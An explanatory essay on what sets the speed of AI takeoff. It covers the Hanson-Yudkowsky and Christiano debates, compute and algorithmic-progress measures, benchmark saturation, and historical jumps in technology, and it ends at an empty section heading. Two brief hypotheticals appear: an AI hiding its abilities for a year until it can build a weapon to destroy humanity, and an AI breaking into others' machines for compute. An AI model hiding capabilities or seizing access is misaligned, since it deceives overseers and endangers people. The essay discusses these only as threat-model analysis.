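# What sets the speed of AI takeoff: engineering effort and social organisation, or the smooth scaling of machine learning

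## Takeoff speed and how progress in AI is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will last and how much the world will have changed before it begins. One view is that the pace follows the computing power used to train AI, which has grown at a fairly steady rate for over a decade, so progress should be gradual and predictable. Another is that the pace depends on ideas, skilled engineering and who decides to commit money and people, so an advance can come years ahead of the trend.

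### Speed and continuity

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of the argument, defines takeoff as ending when a system is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. It calls a takeoff "soft" if the AI improves itself over years or decades. An abrupt takeoff with little earlier impact on the world is usually called a "hard takeoff", "fast takeoff" or "foom".

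These words conflate speed and continuity, which can vary independently. Speed is how much progress happens in a given amount of calendar time, while continuity depends on whether each advance lands near the level that earlier progress predicted. An advance well above that level is a jump, or discontinuity. A field that improves by 1% a year and then gains 10% in an afternoon has made a jump, even though its overall progress has been slow.

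For AI, the more important case is progress that is continuous but fast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is very steep. Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A takeoff is therefore gradual if slightly weaker systems have already had almost as large an impact, however quickly it happens.

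### The 2008 debate

The argument took shape in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued for an abrupt takeoff, mainly on the basis of recursion. Someone who buys a bond and spends the interest collects returns linearly, y = mt. If they reinvest the interest, the total grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, which gives an exponential, y = e^(mt). Human knowledge has grown while human brains have stayed much the same, but an AI that redesigned its own methods would also get better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky concluded that this loop should either fizzle out or explode, because only a very finely tuned law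 of diminishing returns would produce a gentle climb on a human timescale.

A reader objected under the post that m can take any value. This is a good objection, because the equation alone is as compatible with a takeoff lasting a century as with one lasting a weekend. Yudkowsky conceded in the post that no mathematics would predict the trajectory in numbers, and he kept to the qualitative prediction.

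Other parts of the case need no recursion, such as an overhang, which is a stock of unused compute or ideas. Yudkowsky thought that computer hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump. An AI that was improving itself slowly might also get 10,000 times as much computing power by renting it or by breaking into other people's machines. Even if that made the AI only ten times faster, it might set off runaway growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction without any change in the physics.

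By 10 December, Yudkowsky and Hanson were no closer to agreement. In *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) discussed how two people who both try to be rational can continue to disagree. Hanson replied with a post the same day, asking what the core argument was supposed to be. He took the claim to be that one AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. That would mean more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, far outside what growth economists or most AI researchers would expect. Hanson wrote that two factors that feed each other can produce explosive growth on paper, but in practice dozens of factors grow together and the total usually follows an ordinary exponential. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had misread him about the week. He said the AI might need some years to reach the critical point, and the argument would still hold if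 the foom took two years.

Hanson's positive case rests on economic history. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three events in the last few million years in which overall growth rose suddenly and stayed up: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went in that time without causing such a rise, so one new factor, such as a machine's ability to edit its own design, probably will not cause one either. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls the resulting prior useful but weak.

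In the 2011 debate, the disagreement that bears most directly on causes was about the size of the insights behind progress. Hanson cited research on innovation, from locomotives onwards, in which the vast majority of progress consists of many small gains. Yudkowsky agreed that this describes the later stages but held that a few very large insights come first. The size of the insights affects how far one team can get ahead. If progress takes sixty insights, one team may have thirty that its rival lacks while the rival has the other thirty, so neither leads by much. A team can gain a larger lead if progress depends on a single insight that nobody else has.

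### Christiano's test

By 2018 the chief defender of the gradual view was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases the case on two premises. The first is that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would matter almost as much, because it would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

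As Alexander relates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano also made the view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Output now doubles about every 25 years, a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. The test is therefore whether the world economy goes through a period of roughly 20% annual growth before growing much faster. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

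Yudkowsky replied that world output is the wrong measure. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road long after the cars work, so AI that can drive may add nothing to output before far stronger AI arrives. An AI with its own aims might also conceal its abilities. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and would need to reach 800 for the AI to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year, during which economic growth looks normal. In both cases, capability rises smoothly while output stays on its old trend and then breaks from it, so the result counts as a hard takeoff by Christiano's test.

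Yudkowsky also rejects the second premise outright. He argues that a precursor can contain nearly all of the ideas and have almost none of the effect. For example, nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Christiano answers, mainly in discussing the gap between chimpanzees and humans, that AI companies care about usefulness, so they will not leave easy improvements unused until someone finds them by accident. This answer depends on how many capable people are looking for improvements and where they look, so the gradual account needs a social premise as well as a technical one.

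The complaint about output seems right. It shows that economic statistics would be a poor way to find out whether capability will jump, and that anyone who wants to know what drives AI progress has to measure the systems directly. It does not show that capability will jump.

### Training compute and effective compute

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, name the present-day camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect existing designs to reach general intelligence through more compute, with better algorithms helping only a little. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that reaching it will take significant work beyond scaling. These camps do not correspond neatly to gradual and hard takeoff, since a scaling maximalist may well expect AI to speed up AI research and the last stretch to go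 very quickly. Comparing the two camps' claims, however, requires a common unit for compute and ideas.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. According to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for the leading models since 2010. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

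Suppose a laboratory needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score with its old method, and 2.5 × 10²³ with a new one. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The laboratory then trains its next model with the new method on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times its original budget. In the old method's terms, the new model has an effective compute of 4 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the original budget. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. Extra compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 20, or 54%, of the advance, and the better method accounts for the other 46%.

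### Years of progress, time horizons and the ECI

Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Three yardsticks for what comes out recur in the cases that follow.

The simplest method converts an advance into years of progress. One fits a line to past results on some measure, finds how far the new system scores above the line at its date, and divides that gap by the line's yearly slope. If game-playing programs have gained 50 rating points a year and a new one scores 200 points above the line, the jump equals four years of progress at the earlier rate.

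Whether AI progress looks like a jump depends on how it is measured. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about some benchmark, but the one-year rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. These steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst who later uses that scale will see no jump, though people who lived through the second step will disagree.

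The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes with a given probability. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. The human times come from skilled people with little context, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

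METR fits one curve to each model. The chance of success on a task of length t is σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because σ(0) is one half, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

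The third yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so that analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It draws on item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. In that theory, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

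*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts item response theory by treating a whole benchmark as a single question and a model's average score as its chance of a right answer. The paper uses 1,324 scores to estimate the abilities of 179 models together with the difficulties and slopes of 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates or compute, which matters if the result is to serve as evidence about either.

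On the raw scale, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, the formula gives GPT-4 an expected score of σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.0)) = σ(−1.6), or 17%, and GPT-5 an expected score of σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.0)) = σ(2.6), or 93%. The fitting runs this calculation backwards, finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for a table of scores.

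The best models improved by about 0.55 of these units a year. For its published index, Epoch AI rescales the units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, the trend is about 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which release of Sonnet is set at 130. When the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

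A single number doesn't show how a model's ability varies between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image benchmark. A large gain in one skill may barely change the index, and a laboratory may inflate it by training heavily for popular benchmarks.

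### Saturation at the frontier

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum, which according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* tends to happen within one to three years. The ECI formula shows why saturation is a problem for the models people most want to measure. On a benchmark with difficulty 1.0 and slope 4, a score of 99% implies an ability of 2.15, and 99.5% implies 2.32. That difference equals almost four months of progress, but a few errors in the answer key can easily shift a score by half a percentage point. Between 50% and 50.5%, the same half point changes the estimate by about three days of progress.

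Harder benchmarks help, but scores near zero cause the same problem as scores near the maximum. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, it is hard to estimate how difficult the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their own method overstates the difficulty of the newest ones.

The time horizon has a similar problem, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted in January that even the enlarged suite had relatively few of them. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much that figure depended on choices in the analysis. The suite held about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because they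 included a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

In another check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's results, its estimated horizon dropped to nine hours. Without the unexpected failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Estimates near the edge of the suite therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve, when they should depend on data.

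METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is seven months of progress at the 2019–2025 pace, so a model that appears to be half a year ahead of the trend may be on it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Changes in the rate of progress are also hard to detect. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the rate, and under moderate noise their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed. They recommend using the method as a prompt for closer investigation, which seems reasonable given these results.

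### Dividing the trend between compute and methods

Researchers can use a long series of ability scores to estimate how much of the trend is due to compute. Ho and colleagues write a model's ability as C = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the gain in ability per unit increase in ln F, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. The models in a generation share algorithms and data but differ in compute, so the slope of ability against ln F should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Using this value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

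On these central figures, better methods would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, a little over half of the total trend of 0.55. That would fit neither a pure scaling account nor one in which compute hardly matters. But the estimate is uncertain, because the yearly gain from methods could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k, and each generation contributed only four models. The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check.

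Measuring b also doesn't show whether ideas or engineering set the pace of progress. Because b is whatever remains after accounting for compute, it includes new algorithms, cleaner data and months of tuning. A rise in b therefore looks the same whether it came from one researcher's insight or the work of three hundred engineers.

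## What a sudden jump in capability can show about its cause

Long-run trends are poor evidence about causes, because everything that might drive AI progress has grown at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that headcount at AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. If capability depended only on headcount, a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute would still be a straight line, because both inputs grow exponentially.

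A jump seems to offer a way round this, since capability moved at a moment when compute, apparently, did not. The inference has three premises:

1. Training compute grew smoothly.
2. With fixed methods, capability is a smooth function of training compute.
3. Capability jumped.

If all three are true, something other than training compute caused the jump. This inference follows from the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, C = k ln F + b. If compute F rose no faster than usual, an unusual rise in ability C must come from b. But b includes everything that compute doesn't explain, and even a faulty benchmark can raise it. The argument can therefore count against a pure scaling account, but it doesn't show which rival account is right.

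### The size of a single training run

The fivefold figure is the slope of a line through many models, and an individual run can lie well off it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5- to 11.8-fold for 2022–2024 and notes that most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal. With data this uncertain, outsiders could easily miss a run several times larger than the trend.

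Developers also have a good deal of choice over the compute in a run, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomic. A company that usually trains for three months could therefore triple its compute by training for nine, with the same chips and methods.

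A jump in capability could look like an improvement in methods when much of it came from compute that was left out of the count. This can happen with distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that analysts usually count only the small model's compute, which makes the method look thirty or more times as efficient. Part of that apparent gain comes from the compute used to train the larger model.

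### Smooth ability and abrupt success

The premise that capability rises smoothly with compute is based on model families such as Llama, and four models per generation are too few to rule out a kink in the curve. The premise is also harder to apply if a method's value changes with scale, as it does for some methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Even if average ability improves smoothly, success at a particular task may not. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of its jobs. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Anyone who tracked only finished jobs would see a useless system become a reliable one after a modest improvement in accuracy per step.

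Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. That threshold depends on the multiplication factor, which is the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces. In a written debate over Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky pointed to the huge gap in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). After 10,000 rounds, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 at the lower factor and grow to about 22 billion at the higher one.

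Christiano expects a gradual change in how long an AI would take to set off runaway self-improvement with no human help. In a second conversation a few days later, he, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed his guess that this time might halve each year. Cotra suggested that both men expect the time to go from infinite to finite at some point. Yudkowsky thinks the first finite value will be small, while Christiano thinks it will be large and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. Because it concerns the task of improving AI, data on how smoothly compute has grown will not settle it.

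### Ahead of which trend?

Whether there was a jump can depend on the skill measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026 with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year, so Astra's lead was worth less than two months of progress. Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering.

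The apparent size of a jump also depends on the unit used to measure it. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of schedule using a unit based on handicap stones, and about ten using rating points directly. After the first estimate, Yudkowsky complained that anyone can look back and find a measure that makes a surprise look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier Go programs dated from 2014, before the jump. That is the right kind of defence, because a trend drawn in advance leaves less room for hindsight.

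The horizontal axis is just as important. Christiano would plot skill at Go against research spending as well as against the date. A large laboratory had replaced individual programmers, so progress could be sudden over time but still smooth as a function of spending. Yudkowsky granted this for the sake of argument, and inferred that general AI will avoid a similar jump only if everyone is already spending as much as they can by the time it arrives.

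Release dates also distort measures of progress. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly, and the size of each visible step to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. Suppose companies usually hold new models back for six months, and one company then releases a model immediately. That model will appear six months ahead of a trend built from release dates, although nobody has developed anything faster.

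### Rival explanations of a jump

A new idea and concentrated engineering both raise b, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. The best evidence is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component and measure how far performance falls. An idea deserves the credit if a single component accounts for most of the gain, but if the gain is spread over dozens of components, the credit belongs to the people who built them and made them work together. The speed of imitation is weaker evidence. Rivals should be able to copy a simple idea soon after they learn of it, but they may need much longer to rebuild a large team's skills and tools.

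Better data is harder to place in this division. Epoch AI argues that it may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs. A company could therefore produce a jump in capability by buying better data, without a new algorithm or extra training compute. Such a jump fits best under engineering, because it comes from a great deal of paid, skilled work.

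A lagging developer can improve suddenly while the frontier barely advances. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. On one subjective weighting of the data, that amount falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. Followers can use methods that others have already tested and sometimes distil a leader's model.

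Yudkowsky's example of a sudden jump is an AI system that doesn't work until its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes training more stable. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but said that it doesn't happen to the best systems, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. A jump should therefore be measured against the best earlier system anywhere, because comparing a company's system only with its own past results will make catching up look like a breakthrough.

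The leading laboratories may already be drawing on a compute overhang. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI compute probably lies outside these laboratories, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their own compute faster than the world's total has grown. Once the leaders hold a much larger share, which may take only a few years, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world produces chips, so this kind of overhang produces a burst of growth followed by a slowdown.

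The unused resource can also be AI itself. Christiano, who generally expects a gradual takeoff, thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are prevented from doing so for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. Their change of mind would be enough to cause the jump.

The table sets out what would distinguish these explanations from one another.

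| Explanation | What changed | Observation that would pick it out |
|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | The compute behind one model | The run's compute is above trend, and the old scaling law predicts the model's score at that compute |
| A new idea | The method | Removing one component removes most of the gain, and rivals catch up soon after learning of it |
| Concentrated engineering | Many methods, the data and how they fit together | Many components, mostly known already, share the gain; the team or its data budget was unusually large; rivals who know the ideas still need a long time to match it |
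| A laggard catching up | One developer's position | The system is far above its developer's past results but not above the best earlier system |
| An overhang | The use of existing compute or ideas | The ingredients existed well beforehand, a decision to use them came shortly before the jump, and growth later falls back to the pace of supply |
| A threshold in the task | The success rate on that task | Accuracy per step rises smoothly while the success rate leaps, and unrelated benchmarks stay on trend |
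| A flaw in the measure | The score or its date | The jump shrinks or disappears with another unit, new test questions or the date on which training ended |

More than one row can fit a single case, as when a laboratory draws on idle chips to train one very large model.

### A model seven months ahead

A capability score can establish little by itself, as the following calculation shows. The calculation is original and only illustrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 3-fold a year for the efficiency of methods, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A model seven months ahead of trend therefore needs 13.5^(7/12), or about 4.6, times the effective compute expected at its date.

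The developer could get this jump by using ordinary methods in a training run 4.6 times the expected size, which the compute trend would have reached about a year later. Or it could keep the run at its expected size and find methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 4.6 over the usual ones, which is nearly 17 months of normal improvement in efficiency. It could also get the same score with a run 2.3 times the expected size and methods twice as efficient as usual.

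An outsider would have to know the training compute to within a factor of about two to tell whether a jump in capability came from a larger training run or a better method. Epoch AI notes that training compute is often unknown.

The figure of 4.6 is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold annual growth in compute and a two- to sixfold improvement in efficiency, which would put the extra effective compute between 3.8 and 7.3 times. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Combined with 4.5-fold growth in compute, the tenfold figure gives 9.2 times. Ho and colleagues' central figures imply about 6.8 times, and using the value of k from a single Llama generation gives anywhere from 5 to 14 times.

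*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put the efficiency gain at three- or fourfold a year, which means the required compute halves every six to eight months. The estimates don't all measure the same thing. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The third, from Epoch AI, measures the compute needed to train a model. A method can make a model much cheaper to run without making it any cheaper to train, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence for that rate than it appears.

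### Innovations and industries

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that jumps depend on how people organise themselves. Christiano thinks large jumps occur where few people have been working. A new technology starts as an "innovation", with a small budget and many easy improvements still available. If it proves important, it attracts money and people and becomes an "industry" that improves in smaller, more regular steps. He said in 2021 that deep learning was already a stereotypical industry, in which a new idea increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

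Simple statistics support this. If a year's progress is the sum of n independent contributions of similar size, its variation relative to the total shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 4 contributions to 400 makes the relative variation ten times smaller. But this holds only if no single contribution can dwarf the rest. If one insight can be worth more than everything else combined, additional researchers may find it sooner, but progress will still jump when they do. Christiano's argument therefore depends on Hanson's assumption that progress consists mostly of small gains.

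Cause and effect may also run the other way. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts many researchers because many people can make them and get paid for it. A field that depends on a few very large ideas has less to offer most researchers. If so, the number of people working on AI is good evidence about the kind of progress available now, but much weaker evidence about the kind available in ten years.

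Critics also object that the boundaries of a "crowded field" can be redrawn after the fact. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Similarly, if a small group built extremely powerful AI with some unfamiliar "Technology X", a defender of Christiano's view could claim that the theory still held because Technology X was not crowded, even though AI was.

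Christiano replies that if a result is obviously valuable, many people will pursue it by every route they can see, including very different ones. In fields with heavy spending, most progress has been gradual on most measures, even though one could tell the story of Technology X about solar panels, fusion reactors or semiconductors. New technologies also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace, and in an important field investors usually notice them well before they take the lead. An observer can therefore plot a continuous curve for each technology and estimate where the two will cross. He accepts that a private project can look abrupt from outside if it puts in, say, 20 person-years of work before announcing anything.

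This answer is reasonable as long as people name the goal before they see the result. But it turns the theory into a claim about how often jumps happen, so one surprise would not refute it, and a good record of smooth progress would not rule out an exception in the case that matters most.

### Late money

Yudkowsky doubts that investors will spread their money so thoroughly. He argues that even if a slightly worse AI exists, it may not be the one that a company's board decides to spend $100 million on scaling up. He thinks technical advances very often happen where there is too little investment for efforts to overlap. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with corporate computing resources was trying to build a similar system.

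Yudkowsky takes the gradual view to imply that nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial path to general AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. That would require the path and its profitability to be widely known. He accepts that this could happen, and that some highly competitive industries do work this way, but he rejects treating it as the default because earlier inventors often succeeded by leaving the popular route.

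Yudkowsky's evidence from financial markets is less convincing. In September 2021, markets were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property company, several weeks after he had first read about them. He added that markets had also been slow to price in Covid and the mortgage crisis, and asked why investment in AI should come early and smoothly if even traders react late. Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down by 2.5% over two weeks before dropping another 1.5%. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in markets closer to the company. Neither set of figures shows much, because prices ought to move suddenly when there is real news, even if every trader is well informed.

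Christiano offered a better test when he predicted that competition would erode Nvidia's markup on AI chips, which he put at about tenfold. He had already been wrong in expecting Google to compete more aggressively for that market. Epoch AI's data suggest that Nvidia's position stayed strong. Its H100 led a surge in AI computing capacity in 2023, and its Blackwell chips later accounted for most new spending. This does not refute the prediction, because sales can stay strong while markup falls, but it is some evidence against the view that rivals quickly enter very profitable markets.

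Christiano has done better on the overall scale of investment. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach the trillions. According to Epoch AI, the broader category of capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Christiano also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. The timing of investment therefore matters to both of their positions. A steady rise in spending favours gradual progress, even if the technology could support a jump. But if spending rose suddenly, capability could jump even if every technical relationship is smooth.

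### Compute as a human decision

The scaling account and the sociological account are compatible, because training runs grow only when people decide to pay for them. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips is rising 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. If we divide that growth using logarithms, as before, about three quarters comes from higher spending and about one quarter from better chips. The split is rough because the two rates cover different periods, but it means that most of the smooth trend in compute comes from a series of budget decisions.

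A jump from an unusually large run can support both accounts. The extra compute made the model better, and the model had that compute because someone took a larger risk than their competitors did. Whether compute or people caused the jump depends on what one wants to predict. A scaling law may be enough to forecast the score of a run that a company has already funded, but forecasting whether anyone will fund the run requires some knowledge of the company, its investors and its rivals.

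Engineering can also produce a smooth curve. Chips' performance per dollar has improved by an average of 49% a year, but it was flat for a stretch until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Many such spurts in chips, software and data, occurring at different times, can add up to a steady total. Someone who extrapolates that total may forecast well for years without knowing what sustains it, then be badly wrong if the engineers or the money go elsewhere.

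## The atomic bomb, the aeroplane and human evolution as precedents

AI's history is too short to show how often a technology jumps, so both sides appeal to older cases. In 2021 Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and almost everything else, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers' aeroplane supported his argument just as well as the bomb did. But he put most weight on the evolution of humans from apes, because that case involved intelligence itself.

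### Ten large jumps

The most systematic evidence is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a survey of older technologies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

The researchers call a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. Fifteen trends had a large jump, but many of those trends were too sparse or noisy for a surprise to mean much. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and all of these jumps came from ten events.

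| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
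| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
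| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) looked for what the survey's jumps had in common. When smaller and less certain jumps are included, measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for all other measures. Builders can achieve a jump in one feature if they accept a higher cost or a less useful product. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon.

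Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, where a machine can't set a record until it can go the whole way. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts fast. Grace estimates that a missile needs a minimum speed of roughly 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range therefore had to beat the speed record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Neither rocket speeds nor aircraft speeds had to jump for this to happen, and anyone who had followed the two trends separately could have predicted it.

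The businessman Cyrus West Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, put in his own money and kept founding new companies after other people had lost interest. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years but made little difference to the size of the jump.

On average, each trend in the survey had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, which suggests about a 1% chance that a given trend will jump in the next ten years. Such jumps contributed 14% of all progress, and that figure is the better starting point for estimating the chance that a particular milestone, such as human-level AI, will arrive as part of a jump.

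Progress also tended to change pace when a jump occurred. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and from YBa₂Cu₃O₇ onwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

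### How the choice of cases affects the result

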